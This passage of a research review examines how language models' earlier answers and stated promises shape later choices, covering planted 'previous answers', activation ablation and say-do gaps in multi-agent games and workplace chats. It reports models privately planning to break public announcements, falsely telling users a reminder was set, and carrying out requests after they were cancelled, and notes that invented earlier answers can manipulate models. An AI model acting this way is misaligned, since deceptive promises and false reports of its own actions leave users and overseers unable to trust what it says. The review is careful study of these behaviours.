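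An observer could measure the model's confidence at the time, but high confidence didn't guarantee that its preference would stay the same. When the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference still had an 8.9% chance of switching at least once before the end. Someone watching the reasoning live might see reversals more often, because that figure excludes points where the model was equally confident in a move it later rejected.

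Okcu and colleagues also inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that its second choice was correct. This changed the preferred move in every case where the model's confidence was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6% of cases. To overturn a preference of 0.95, the inserted sentence had to shift the log-odds between the two moves by at least 2.9, about as much as the whole deadline contributes in the invented example. A model that had excluded all further considerations wouldn't respond like this. The lower success rate at high confidence is closer to what weighing would produce, since the same push overturns a weak preference more easily than a strong one. But the sentence appeared as part of the model's own reasoning and stated a conclusion, so it may have worked more like a planted answer than a new reason.

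The experiment can't distinguish between the three models. That would require varying the strength of a single reason, with and without a commitment, which Okcu and colleagues didn't do. Their results also come from one model and one grid layout, and nothing in that setup resembles a promise to another person.

### When an agent should reconsider

Resisting reconsideration helps most when an agent faces the kind of pressure its commitment was meant to withstand. A supplier may set a one-hour deadline to keep buyers from comparing prices. If the agent reopens its rule whenever a supplier does this, the rule protects the company only when there is no such pressure. Other people also rely on commitments. Hatzistavrou points out that decisions give assurance to others, who can't sensibly plan around a choice that is open to constant revision. The manager who stopped checking large orders, for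 example, is relying on the agent to keep to its rule.

But Hatzistavrou treats leaving a decision closed as a default with exceptions. A person has to reconsider if a change in circumstances makes the decision impossible to carry out, and it is rational to reconsider after a major change in goals. A decision that was mistaken from the start, like the one about Paris, shouldn't be shielded from reconsideration either. The purchasing agent has a good reason to reopen the rule when it learns that only one company makes the part, because it can't get a second quote.

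An agent can't check for such exceptions at every step without losing much of the benefit of having decided. Bratman's 1992 paper proposes judging habits of reconsideration by their overall results, and a particular failure to reconsider by whether it came from a good habit. He limits this to cases where the person doesn't stop to deliberate, because he wants to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule worship, which is sticking to a rule when one can see that breaking it would be better. But he conjectures that dropping this limit may suit artificial planners better. A designer would then choose the habit that works best across all the agent's tasks, and the agent would follow it even when an exception looked justified. This makes most sense for an agent that is bad at recognising real exceptions.

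An experiment on the purchasing agent should therefore vary more than the deadline. If doubling the deadline leaves the skip rate at 27%, the promise holds under the pressure it was meant to withstand. If the rate also stays at 27% when the agent learns that the part has only one maker, the promise is leading the agent to disregard a reason that should have changed its mind.

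## How earlier answers pull later ones

People's earlier answers and actions also influence what they say later, and psychologists have studied this since the 1950s. In a common experiment, someone who opposes a policy agrees to write an essay in favour of it, and afterwards tends to view the policy more favourably. The change is larger when people believe they chose to write the essay, and may not happen at all when someone ordered them to. *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main explanations. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel discomfort when their actions and attitudes conflict, and change the attitude to relieve it. Daryl Bem argued that people infer their attitudes from what they have done, which requires no discomfort. Robert Cialdini's work on influence describes how people defend a position once they have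 committed to it, and *Beyond Sycophancy* takes one of its hypotheses from that work.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr and colleagues tried the essay experiment on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They had it write 50 essays praising Vladimir Putin, 50 criticising him and, for comparison, 50 about the normal distribution. Then they told it that the next task was unrelated and that it should give its "true perceptions" of Putin rather than base its answers on the essay. It rated his leadership, impact on Russia, economic record and vision on seven-point scales. It gave each rating in a separate branch of the conversation, with the essay still in context.

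Compared with the control essays, essays of praise raised the ratings by a Cohen's d of 2.2, and critical essays lowered them by 1.8. Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Lehr and colleagues call these effects large next to those in human experiments, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Fifty runs of one model on the same prompt probably vary much less than fifty people with different opinions, and a smaller spread makes d larger even if the average rating moves no further than it would in people.

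The simplest explanation is that praise in the context makes more praise likely. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect and argue that it shouldn't depend on whether the model chose to write the essay. To test this, they ran 900 more conversations. In half, they told GPT-4o it could freely choose which kind of essay to write, but that they already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the other half, they demanded a particular essay.

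When GPT-4o had no choice about which essay to write, writing in praise of Putin raised its rating of him by 0.95 standard deviations compared with writing a control essay, and writing criticism lowered it by 0.81. With a nominal choice, the shifts were 1.24 and 1.09. About three quarters of the effect therefore remained without choice, whereas in people, an order to write the essay should remove most of it.

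Lehr and colleagues accept that a context window effect may explain the shift when GPT-4o had no choice. They take the larger shift when it had a choice as a sign of something like human consistency, and even of a "functional analog" of selfhood, though they don't claim that GPT-4o is conscious. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice, they had Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result.

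However, the offer of a choice is also text in the context. The human writing a model is trained on probably includes many people who praised someone voluntarily and meant it, and others who did so under orders and didn't. More flattery is therefore a likelier continuation if the context shows that the assistant chose to write the flattering essay than if it was told to. This resembles Bem's explanation, except that the model predicts what an author will write instead of inferring its own attitude. The effect of choice does rule out the simplest context window explanation, in which the essay's tone carries over whether or not the assistant had a choice.

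Cummins and colleagues objected in print that the results were context window effects and did not reflect cognitive dissonance. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they offer new data that they say invalidate the objection. Part of the dispute is about how much the word "dissonance" implies. Lehr and colleagues changed "cognitive consistency" in their preprint's title to "cognitive dissonance" for the journal.

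The experiment covers only one model, now an old one, and one politician. If the pattern holds more widely, a rule about second quotes that the purchasing agent volunteered at step 3 would affect its later behaviour somewhat more than the same rule written on the manager's orders. Experiments that force a model to state a commitment might then underestimate the effect of spontaneous ones.

### "Your previous answer"

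The essays don't show how much of the pull comes from the content of what GPT-4o wrote and how much from GPT-4o having written it. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Baihui Wang and Bernard Koch separate the two by keeping a position the same and changing who supposedly held it. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether a young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a scarce hospital bed. The models answered on a scale from 1, strongly favouring one option, to 7, strongly favouring the other. Wang and Koch recorded the probability each model assigned to each number. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose probabilities aren't available, they estimated them from 20 answers.

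Wang and Koch then presented the dilemma again with an extra line, such as "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3". The number was always one that the model had not favoured. In other trials, the line attributed the answer to the user or to another AI assistant. They counted the model as having adopted the planted answer if it now gave that number a higher probability than the one it had originally favoured.

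A companion experiment replaced the claim about an earlier answer with a request to consider the position and evaluate it carefully. The table gives the adoption rates for all four versions. Its last column gives the share of adopted positions that survived a later counterargument.

| Model | Model's own answer | User's answer | Another AI's answer | Request to consider it | Survived counterargument |
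|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% | 31% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% | 47% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% | 27% |

When the line attributed the position to the model itself, Qwen-2.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted it in 80% to 100% of trials. The other five models did so in 12% to 42%, counting both experiments that used this wording. No model adopted the answer attributed to the user more often than the one attributed to itself, which is some evidence against the idea that models simply agree with whoever they are talking to.

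Wang and Koch describe this as a difference between older and newer models. The grouping is loose, because they count Phi-4 as newer here but as older or smaller when they study how far a position is from the model's own. They also acknowledge that the newer models in their sample tend to be more capable. With eight models from several developers, it is hard to say what caused the difference.

Percentages also understate the effect of ownership in the newer models. Attributing the answer to the model itself instead of another AI raised adoption by 74 percentage points in GPT-4o and only 12 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It multiplied the odds of adoption by almost 50 in GPT-4o and by about 3 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

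The newer models adopted the position in 53% to 97% of trials when the line merely asked them to consider it, far more often than when the line said it was their own previous answer, so they were not generally hard to influence. They may have taken the request as a hint about which answer the user wanted. They may also have doubted the claim about a previous answer, since the only sign of one in the conversation was the user's statement. This would be close to prefill awareness, though the false claim appeared in the user's turn. If doubt explains the low rates, those rates are weak evidence of how strongly a genuine earlier answer would affect the same models.

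To find out which words mattered, Wang and Koch ran a smaller test with 20 dilemmas and four models. They removed "your", "Note that" or both. The shortest version said only that "an earlier response" had been 3. Across the four models combined, removing "your" from the full line significantly lowered adoption, but removing "Note that" did not. They conclude that "your" produces the effect.

The word "your" mattered in only two of the four models. Qwen-3.7-Max fits the conclusion, with 36% adoption when the line contained only "your" and 10% when it contained neither phrase. GPT-4o responded strongly only when the line contained both phrases. It adopted the position in 81% of trials with the full line, 24% with only "your", 13% with only "Note that" and 11% with neither. GPT-4o had only 31 trials with the full line, compared with 120 for each of the other models, so the large increase from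 adding "Note that" to "your" had little effect on the combined figures. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini hardly responded to either phrase.

The models' original preferences still limited the effect of a planted answer. In seven of the eight models, each extra step between the planted position and the original favourite reduced the planted position's gain in probability by about 4 to 12 percentage points. This looks more like weighing competing reasons than excluding them, since a model that had excluded its original reasons should be less sensitive to how far the planted position was from its favourite. Wang and Koch see a risk of manipulation, because a user can invent an earlier answer for the model. A series of escalating requests might exploit similar effects, though they didn't test this.

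### Whether adopted answers resist a counterargument

A commitment should also make a model harder to talk out of its position. Wang and Koch tested this by presenting the dilemma again, restating the planted position and adding an argument for the model's original favourite. Seven models still preferred between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted to their original favourites, while Qwen-2.5 still preferred 86%. Wang and Koch conclude that a model defends such a position "simply because it committed to it a round earlier".

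The experiment's design doesn't support this. The counterargument came in a separate conversation, which contained the dilemma and the line about a previous answer, but not the reply in which the model had adopted the position or the sentence or two it had written to justify its choice. The model's weights were the same in both conversations, so nothing it had said in the earlier one could affect the later one.

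The restated line could have affected survival, and so could Wang and Koch's selection of trials. They calculated survival only for positions the model had already adopted, and these probably came disproportionately from dilemmas on which the model was easily swayed. This is the common-cause problem again, with the dilemma as the cause.

Selection alone can make it look as if adopting a position leads a model to defend it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has only a weak preference in 20 of 100 dilemmas. In these, it chooses the planted position 90% of the time without a counterargument and 40% of the time with one. In the other 80, its preference is firm, and it chooses the planted position only 5% of the time without a counterargument and 2% with one. On average, the model adopts 22 of the 100 planted positions when there is no counterargument, and it still chooses 33% of those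 when given one. Among the 78 dilemmas where it didn't adopt the planted position, it chooses that position only 3% of the time when given the counterargument. Adopting a position seems to have made the model about ten times as likely to defend it, although the example assumes that adoption has no effect.

Wang and Koch compare the two kinds of trial in regressions that adjust for the distance of the planted position and the model's original confidence. After the counterargument, models gave the planted position a higher probability if they had adopted it before. The difference was 24 percentage points in Qwen-2.5, 7 in GPT-4o and a statistically insignificant 2 in GPT-5.4-mini. Since the earlier reply was absent from the later conversation, these differences must also come from something about the dilemmas or positions that the regressions don't capture.

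Wang and Koch also found that the way they introduced a position did not affect whether a model kept it once adopted. GPT-4o, for example, kept about 24% of the positions it adopted, whether the planted answer was attributed to itself, the user or another AI. They infer that adopting a position and maintaining it are separate processes. In their account of the method, they write that the challenge repeated the original line, but according to a note on the prompts, the challenge was identical in every condition. If the note is right, the similar rates are unsurprising, because the later conversations were the same.

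To test this properly, an experimenter could present the counterargument to two copies of the conversation, one with the adopted reply and one without.

In another experiment, Wang and Koch did leave a model's genuine earlier answer in the context. The model discussed each dilemma with three copies of itself, which argued for positions the experimenters had assigned. When two of the three copies disagreed with the model's original answer, the probability of that answer fell below 50% in 7% of trials for the five more capable models and in 69% for the two less capable ones. When all three disagreed, the figures were 42% and 92%. GPT-4o was more likely to lose confidence when all three copies agreed with it (19%) than when two disagreed (3%), which a simple tendency to conform wouldn't predict.

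The more capable models were clearly harder to sway, but this may not be because they had already stated an answer. Their weights also made that answer more likely, and the experimenters never tested the models with it removed from the discussion.

### Two conversations that differ by one token

Armstrong placed the earlier answer in the model's own turn and measured its effect on a different question. He used 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes/no questions about each. The questions about chess included whether it is a sport, whether it is an art form and whether it is physically demanding. He asked every pair of questions about the same topic in both orders, for 3,600 ordered pairs.

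He tested 22 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose internal calculations a researcher can therefore inspect and alter. They had between 0.5 billion and about 73 billion weights. In the main version, the system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. Armstrong wrote Yes or No as its answer to one question, asked the other and read off the log-odds of Yes. He calls the difference between the two cases the coupling:

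κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

Here q₁ is the earlier question, a₁ the answer he inserted, q₂ the later question and ℓ the log-odds that the model answers Yes to it. Suppose a model calls chess physically demanding with 70% probability after saying that chess is a sport, and with 50% probability after saying that it isn't. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0, so the coupling is 0.85. The earlier answer pulls the later one in the same direction if the coupling is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

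In 21 of the 22 models, switching the earlier answer from No to Yes changed the probability of a later Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, counting increases and decreases alike. In the other model, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the average change was 71 points. These figures compare an earlier Yes with an earlier No. If the two have equal and opposite effects, either one would change the probability by about half as much relative to no earlier answer.

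One of the two answers Armstrong inserted must also often have been one that the model would almost never give. In about two thirds of the pairs he used to evaluate the instruction-tuned models, the model gave its preferred answer to the later question a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone, and the earlier questions came from the same set. As with a planted promise, the effect of such an answer may differ from that of an answer the model would have given itself.

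### The commitment direction

Because only one token differs, Armstrong could follow its influence through the model. While a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates the list in one layer after another. He recorded the list at the answer token after a Yes and after a No, and subtracted one from the other. He calls the result the commitment direction of that question:

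d_q(l) = h_l(Yes; q) − h_l(No; q)

In this formula, h_l is the list of numbers after layer l. The model has not yet processed the later question at this point, so the question's content cannot influence the result.

Armstrong then compared the commitment directions of different questions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and −1 when they are opposite. The more similar the directions of two questions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with a rank correlation between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model. Part of this correlation could arise because similar questions have similar wording. Adjusting for the similarity of the texts, and of the model's internal state before it answered, reduced the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.68.

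Armstrong tested whether the models use these directions, which a correlation can't show. For each model, he averaged the directions of many questions into one shared direction and removed it, a procedure called ablation. In a band of layers, he replaced the part of each list that lay along the shared direction with its average value in ordinary text. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, this left between −3% and 15% of the coupling, where a negative figure means that the effect slightly reversed. Ablating a random direction in the same layers left 75% to 106%. When he grouped the pairs by the model's confidence, ablating the shared direction left at most 17% of the coupling in any group for any model.

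This is good evidence that the earlier answer influences later ones through one direction. The experiment does not establish that it is a commitment direction, because Armstrong never put the same Yes or No in the user's turn or attributed it to another AI. He therefore cannot separate the effect of having answered from the effect of the word being in the context. The direction may also partly represent "yes" in general, since removing it in some models changed the answers to questions asked on their own, with no earlier answer to be consistent with.

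### When the pull is negative

Earlier answers often had the opposite effect on later ones from what a theory of consistency predicts. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling. In Qwen2.5-14B only 16% did, so an earlier Yes usually made a later Yes less likely.

Some negative couplings make sense. Someone who has called a tomato a fruit might decline to call it a vegetable, to stay consistent. A drive to keep answers compatible would therefore produce couplings of both signs, depending on how the questions relate. But the sign could also change with the system prompt while the questions stayed the same. In the model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 12% of pairs had a positive coupling when the system prompt described a survey respondent, compared with about 81% when it described a helpful assistant.

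At least two thirds of the pairs must have changed sign, although the questions and the weights were the same. A survey respondent and an assistant might hold different opinions about tomatoes, but it is hard to see why consistency would require opposite patterns of opinion in so many cases. The reversal was exceptional, though, as the share of positive couplings changed by at most about 17 percentage points in the other five models Armstrong tested with both prompts.

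He attributes the sign of the coupling mainly to how the later answer responds to the shared direction. When he added a fixed amount of that direction to the conversation containing a No, the answers to some later questions moved towards Yes and others towards No. These shifts predicted the sign much better than how strongly the earlier answer had registered along the direction.

Training affects the response too. Instruction tuning raised the share of questions that moved in the opposite direction from 0% to 49% in Mistral-7B, from 21% to 43% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0% to 14% in Qwen3-4B. The share was 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which comes from the same base model as Qwen3-4B. Two developers could train identical weights differently and end up with models that react in opposite ways to the same earlier answer.

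The influence also depends less on a few attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, in larger models. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, the ten most important heads could reproduce all of the influence, but in models with 70 to 72 billion weights they reproduced only 28% to 40% of it. Identifying the responsible heads in a small model therefore doesn't establish that a few similar heads produce the influence in a large one.

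The purchasing agent's earlier answer that a supplier is reliable could therefore make it more or less willing to call the supplier's price fair. The essay experiment with GPT-4o suggests more willing, since a favourable essay led to favourable ratings. But that experiment used several paragraphs of praise and then asked about the man praised, whereas Armstrong used one-word answers and different questions. Longer answers contain arguments and a tone that can carry over, and Armstrong's results don't show how these combine with the effect of a bare Yes.

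### What removing the pull costs

If earlier answers bias later ones, a developer might want to remove the shared direction whenever the model runs. Armstrong measured the side effects of doing this, including the change in perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but by 81% in Qwen3-32B. In Gemma-2-27B, it reached 15 times its normal value, and accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell by 23 percentage points.

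Most of this damage came from changing the first token of the text, which receives a large share of the attention in many models. When Armstrong left that token unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B. The removal still worked, leaving at most 14% of the coupling.

The models' answers to single questions were harder to protect. Even with the first token unchanged, Qwen3-4B kept the same yes or no on only 66% of questions and Qwen3-1.7B on only 60%. Sixteen of the 19 models kept the same answer on at least 90%. Armstrong advises against using the method in a deployed system without testing it on the intended task. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that reaches its purchasing agent through a provider's interface couldn't apply it.

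He did not test tasks in which a model must stay consistent across turns. If an agent's opinion of a supplier no longer affected its judgement of the price, the agent might also be less likely to follow its own rule about second quotes.

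## Whether agents keep the promises they state

The purchasing agent can keep or break its rule about second quotes, but not its opinion of a supplier. A promise like this is also owed to someone, who can release the speaker from it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commitment by who owes the act, to whom, what the act is, the condition that calls for it, the time allowed and what would release the speaker. If the manager has read the plan from step 3, the agent owes her a second quote on any order above $5,000 before the order goes out, unless she says that one quote will do.

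In the 1960s, the philosopher John Searle set out conditions for a sound promise. Roughly, the speaker must be able to do the act and intend to, the hearer must want it done, and it can't be obvious that the speaker would do it anyway. The words must also count as taking on an obligation. So when an agent doesn't do what it promised, the promise may have been unsound from the start, because the agent couldn't keep it or never intended to.

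Researchers often report a say-do gap, which is how often an agent fails to do what it said it would do. This rate doesn't measure how much promising changed the agent's behaviour.

### Announcements in one-shot games

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six well-known games with three to five players. In one of these, the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. With five diners, switching to the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the diner's own share of the bill, so each diner does better by switching, whatever the others order. But if everyone orders the expensive dish, each diner nets $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

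Each prompt stated what the model and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for the model's actual choice. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same ones. The model therefore read a promise attributed to it, much like the invented "previous answer" in *Beyond Sycophancy*. The prompt told it to maximise its payout, and it faced no penalty for breaking its word.

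On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The design makes a high rate likely, because Shi and colleagues covered every possible announcement, so a model that ignored its own would match it only by chance. It would match half the time in the three games with two options and one time in six in the three games with six. Such a model would depart from its announcement in 66.7% of cases on average, which is GPT-5-mini's rate at every group size. GPT-5-mini's rates in the individual games also fit this pattern, so its announcements may have made no difference to its choices.

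The overall average of 56.6% is what we would expect if the models repeated their announcement in about 15% of scenarios and ignored it in the rest. For Qwen3-30B, the same calculation gives 56% of scenarios.

An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. In the El Farol Bar game, going to the bar earns $10 if fewer than half of the players go and loses $5 otherwise, while staying home earns nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in all 14 scenarios with three or four players. If it had ignored its announcements, it would have done the opposite in only about half of them. Announcing an action seems to have made the model less likely to take it, just as an earlier Yes made a later Yes less likely in many of Armstrong's models.

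Models broke their word in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain by it without harming the group, and in 38.4% of the cases where they could gain at the group's expense. The lower second rate may not reflect much concern for the other players, since the two kinds of cases mostly came up in different games.

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most models, the reasoning usually showed little or no sign that the model had noticed it was breaking its announcement. This is consistent with the announcements having little influence on the choices, although the prompt asked only for brief reasoning.

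### Deviations planned in advance

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a second experiment with the same six games, in which the models wrote their own announcements. Five copies of one model played ten rounds together, and the researchers repeated this 20 times for each game and model. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan stating what it would do and what it would announce. It then made its announcement, read the others' announcements and chose an action. After seeing the results, it rated how much it trusted each of the others, and its next planning prompt included these ratings.

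The table gives the percentage of choices that contradicted the agent's announcement. The figure in brackets is the share of those choices where the announcement already differed from the agent's private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
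| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

In the three cases where a model broke almost all of its announcements, it had already planned nearly every break. No model was consistently reliable or unreliable across all the games. The range given in the paper's abstract, from perfect honesty to near-total deviation, combines Claude's lowest deviation rate with Llama's highest, although the abstract attributes it to the same model. One model covered the whole range only in the first round, when Claude broke every announcement in the Diner's Dilemma and none in Weakest Link.

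An agent that promises something it already plans not to do has made what Searle calls an insincere promise, which is different from a commitment that fades. Suppose the purchasing agent privately notes at step 2 that it will promise second quotes to reassure the manager, then order from the first supplier anyway. It makes the promise at step 3 and places the order at step 60. The probability of a second quote was low before the promise and stayed low after it, so no commitment weakened between those steps.

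A promise can fade only if the agent first plans to keep it and then breaks it. Most of GPT-5.2's broken promises in the Volunteer's Dilemma fit this pattern, since it had planned to break its promise in only about 4% of these cases. But it read the other agents' announcements between planning and acting, and these may have changed its choice. As Shi and colleagues point out, the plans are also only what the models wrote about their intentions, and something else may have produced the choices.

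The final prompt repeated both the agent's private plan and its public announcement. When these differed, the agent could not follow both, so an agent that broke its public promise may have been keeping the private commitment in its plan. GPT-5.2 almost always followed the plan in such cases in the Diner's Dilemma. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it followed the announcement in 93% of them, although the other agents' announcements may have contributed to this.

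A say-do gap can also shrink because an agent changes only what it says. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's rate of broken announcements fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second. Its average payoff stayed at about $2, so it was still ordering the expensive dish but had mostly stopped announcing the cheap one. In Public Goods, where players put tokens into a shared pool, Claude did change its actions. Its rising payoffs imply that its average contribution grew from zero to about two of its five tokens.

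An agent can earn less by relying on other agents' announcements. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned an average of $0.02 a round, while each Claude agent averaged $2.62. The researchers think that Llama treated announcements as commitments and Claude treated them as cheap talk, the economists' term for non-binding messages that cost nothing to send.

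### Agreeing to follow a rule

An agent at work may have less to gain from breaking its word than a player in these games. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on workplace decisions from 12 regulated fields. They first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, then presented the decision and challenged the model's choice. Some versions included pressure such as an urgent deadline or a manager's insistence.

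In all 5,760 runs, another model rated the agent's stated commitment to the rules as strong or absolute. In the main condition, the agent's final choice still broke the rules in 2.9% of runs for Gemma4-31B, 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 6.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

These low rates don't show that stating a commitment kept the models from breaking the rules. The rules were in the system prompt, and no runs left out the question about commitment for comparison. Every model always voiced a strong commitment, so the say-do gap here equals the rate of rule-breaking.

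Kang and colleagues tested whether an agent stays the same when its operator replaces the model but keeps the instructions and memory. In two of the three pairs of models, a swap changed compliance by about 3 percentage points. Asking the new model about its commitment would not have revealed this change.

The experiment's main condition included a description of a rule-abiding assistant and three first-person notes about times it had resisted pressure. Gemma followed the rules in 97.1% of runs with this material and 91.2% without it, while the other two models barely changed. The researchers removed the description and the notes together, so the notes may not be what helped Gemma.

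Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, reports much larger gaps in six older models. The models were asked to check 50 files by opening each one individually, but they also had a tool that could process the files in a batch. In the default condition, no model followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions, although Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow it in all ten of its sessions.

However, Shin summarises the default wording as "check these files", which doesn't clearly rule out a batch tool. When the instruction explicitly ruled out batch reading, four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time. Llama 3.3 reached only 10% and GPT-4o stayed at 0%. Those two results are better evidence of a broken promise than the default figure, which may partly reflect an unclear instruction.

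It can be hard to tell from an agent's text whether it did what it said it would. Shin showed nine people the text from 29 pairs of sessions, without the record of tool calls. The model had followed the procedure in 15 of these cases, and the majority of raters recognised none of them.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

Suppose the purchasing agent tells the manager that it will check on Monday whether the second supplier has replied. If nothing restarts the program on Monday, the agent won't check, however committed it was when it made the promise. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment. The promise fails Searle's ability condition as soon as the agent makes it, so it goes unkept even if no later reason outweighs it.

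In one study, four small open-weight models received 293 requests for things like reminders, callbacks and news of an external event. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run again, 45.9% of their responses failed. Some promised something the model could not do, and others falsely claimed that the reminder was already set. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, was 4.4%, although it also judged the responses.

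When the small models had no way to do what the user asked, telling them that they ran only when the user wrote to them cut their failures nearly in half. Telling them this made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. All five models sometimes promised to do something later without calling the tool that would have scheduled it. In such cases the agent can keep its promise, but it has not arranged to act at the right time.

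### Who can release an agent from a promise

A released promise should no longer give an agent any reason to act, however strong that reason once was. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow this rule in scripted workplace chats. In one, Alice asks the agent to book a room once an agenda is final, and the agent promises to do so. Someone later cancels the request, and the agenda becomes final one or twenty steps after that. The researchers wrote the promise themselves and kept it identical in every version.

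The researchers think Alice can release the agent from the promise, and so can anyone she names or the operator's policy authorises. Her manager can't do so by rank alone. Since people might reasonably disagree about this, the researchers left out most of the manager's cancellations when they scored runs without a policy. The table gives the results of those runs.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Acted after the requester had cancelled | Dropped it on an unauthorised person's or bot's word without asking |
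|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

Qwen3.5-9B often told Alice that it understood and would not book the room, then booked it when the agenda was final, as it had first promised. The context also contained Alice's original request, so the model may have been following that request rather than its earlier promise.

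Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol had the opposite problem. After a colleague of Alice's directly told them not to book the room, they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively. Their rates in the last column are lower because that column also includes runs where a colleague only hinted or the message came from a bot, and they were less likely to act on those without asking. Llama's high rate in that column is mostly due to forgetting, since it dropped promises just as often when nobody had cancelled them.

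A paragraph stating who may cancel a request reduced unauthorised cancellations to 21% for Qwen3.8-27B and 1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. With the paragraph, Qwen3.5-9B still acted on cancelled promises in 75% of runs. Information about whether the agent still had to keep the promise helped with that error. When agents kept and updated their own list of commitments, four of the five models tested this way stopped carrying out cancelled promises.

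Models also carried out cancelled promises when told to by someone with no authority to revive them. In runs without a policy, a colleague told the model to go ahead after Alice had cancelled. Five of the six models did so in 67% to 100% of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 8%. Most models' behavior seems to have depended more on which message came last than on who sent it.

### Why an answer may pull when a promise doesn't bind

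In all of Armstrong's models, a single Yes or No shifted later answers, even though nobody had asked the model to stand by it. Yet models in the games often didn't do what they had explicitly announced. Researchers measured the two effects differently, which explains part of this contrast. Armstrong compared conversations with different earlier answers, whereas a say-do gap is measured only in conversations that contain a promise. A promise can therefore affect what an agent does even if the agent usually breaks it.

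The one-shot games allow a fairer comparison because the model's own announcement varied while the game and the other announcements stayed the same. The announcement's influence on the model's action ranged from undetectable in GPT-5-mini to strong in Qwen3-30B. So some models respond to a stated promise, even one that someone else wrote for them.

Payoffs probably explain much of the remaining contrast. Armstrong's models had nothing to gain from either answer, while the game prompts told the models to maximise their payout. The models that Kang and colleagues tested had no payout to maximise, and they rarely broke the rules. Even perfect honesty may reflect self-interest. Claude's payoffs in Weakest Link show that all five copies always made the maximum effort, which is also each copy's best choice when the others do the same.

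But Llama's behaviour in the Diner's Dilemma doesn't fit this explanation. It usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so each copy earned about $3.80 a round less than it could have by ordering the dish it had announced. Last-minute changes don't explain this either, because Llama had planned nearly all of these deviations.

Distance in the context can't explain why models broke their announcements in the games, because the final prompt repeated the announcement just before the model chose. Distance could matter in longer tasks. Wei and colleagues found that models dropped between 8% and 64% of promises that nobody had cancelled, but these figures combine the short and long gaps. They also include one task where the request left out necessary information, so the models sometimes had a good reason to ask instead of acting.

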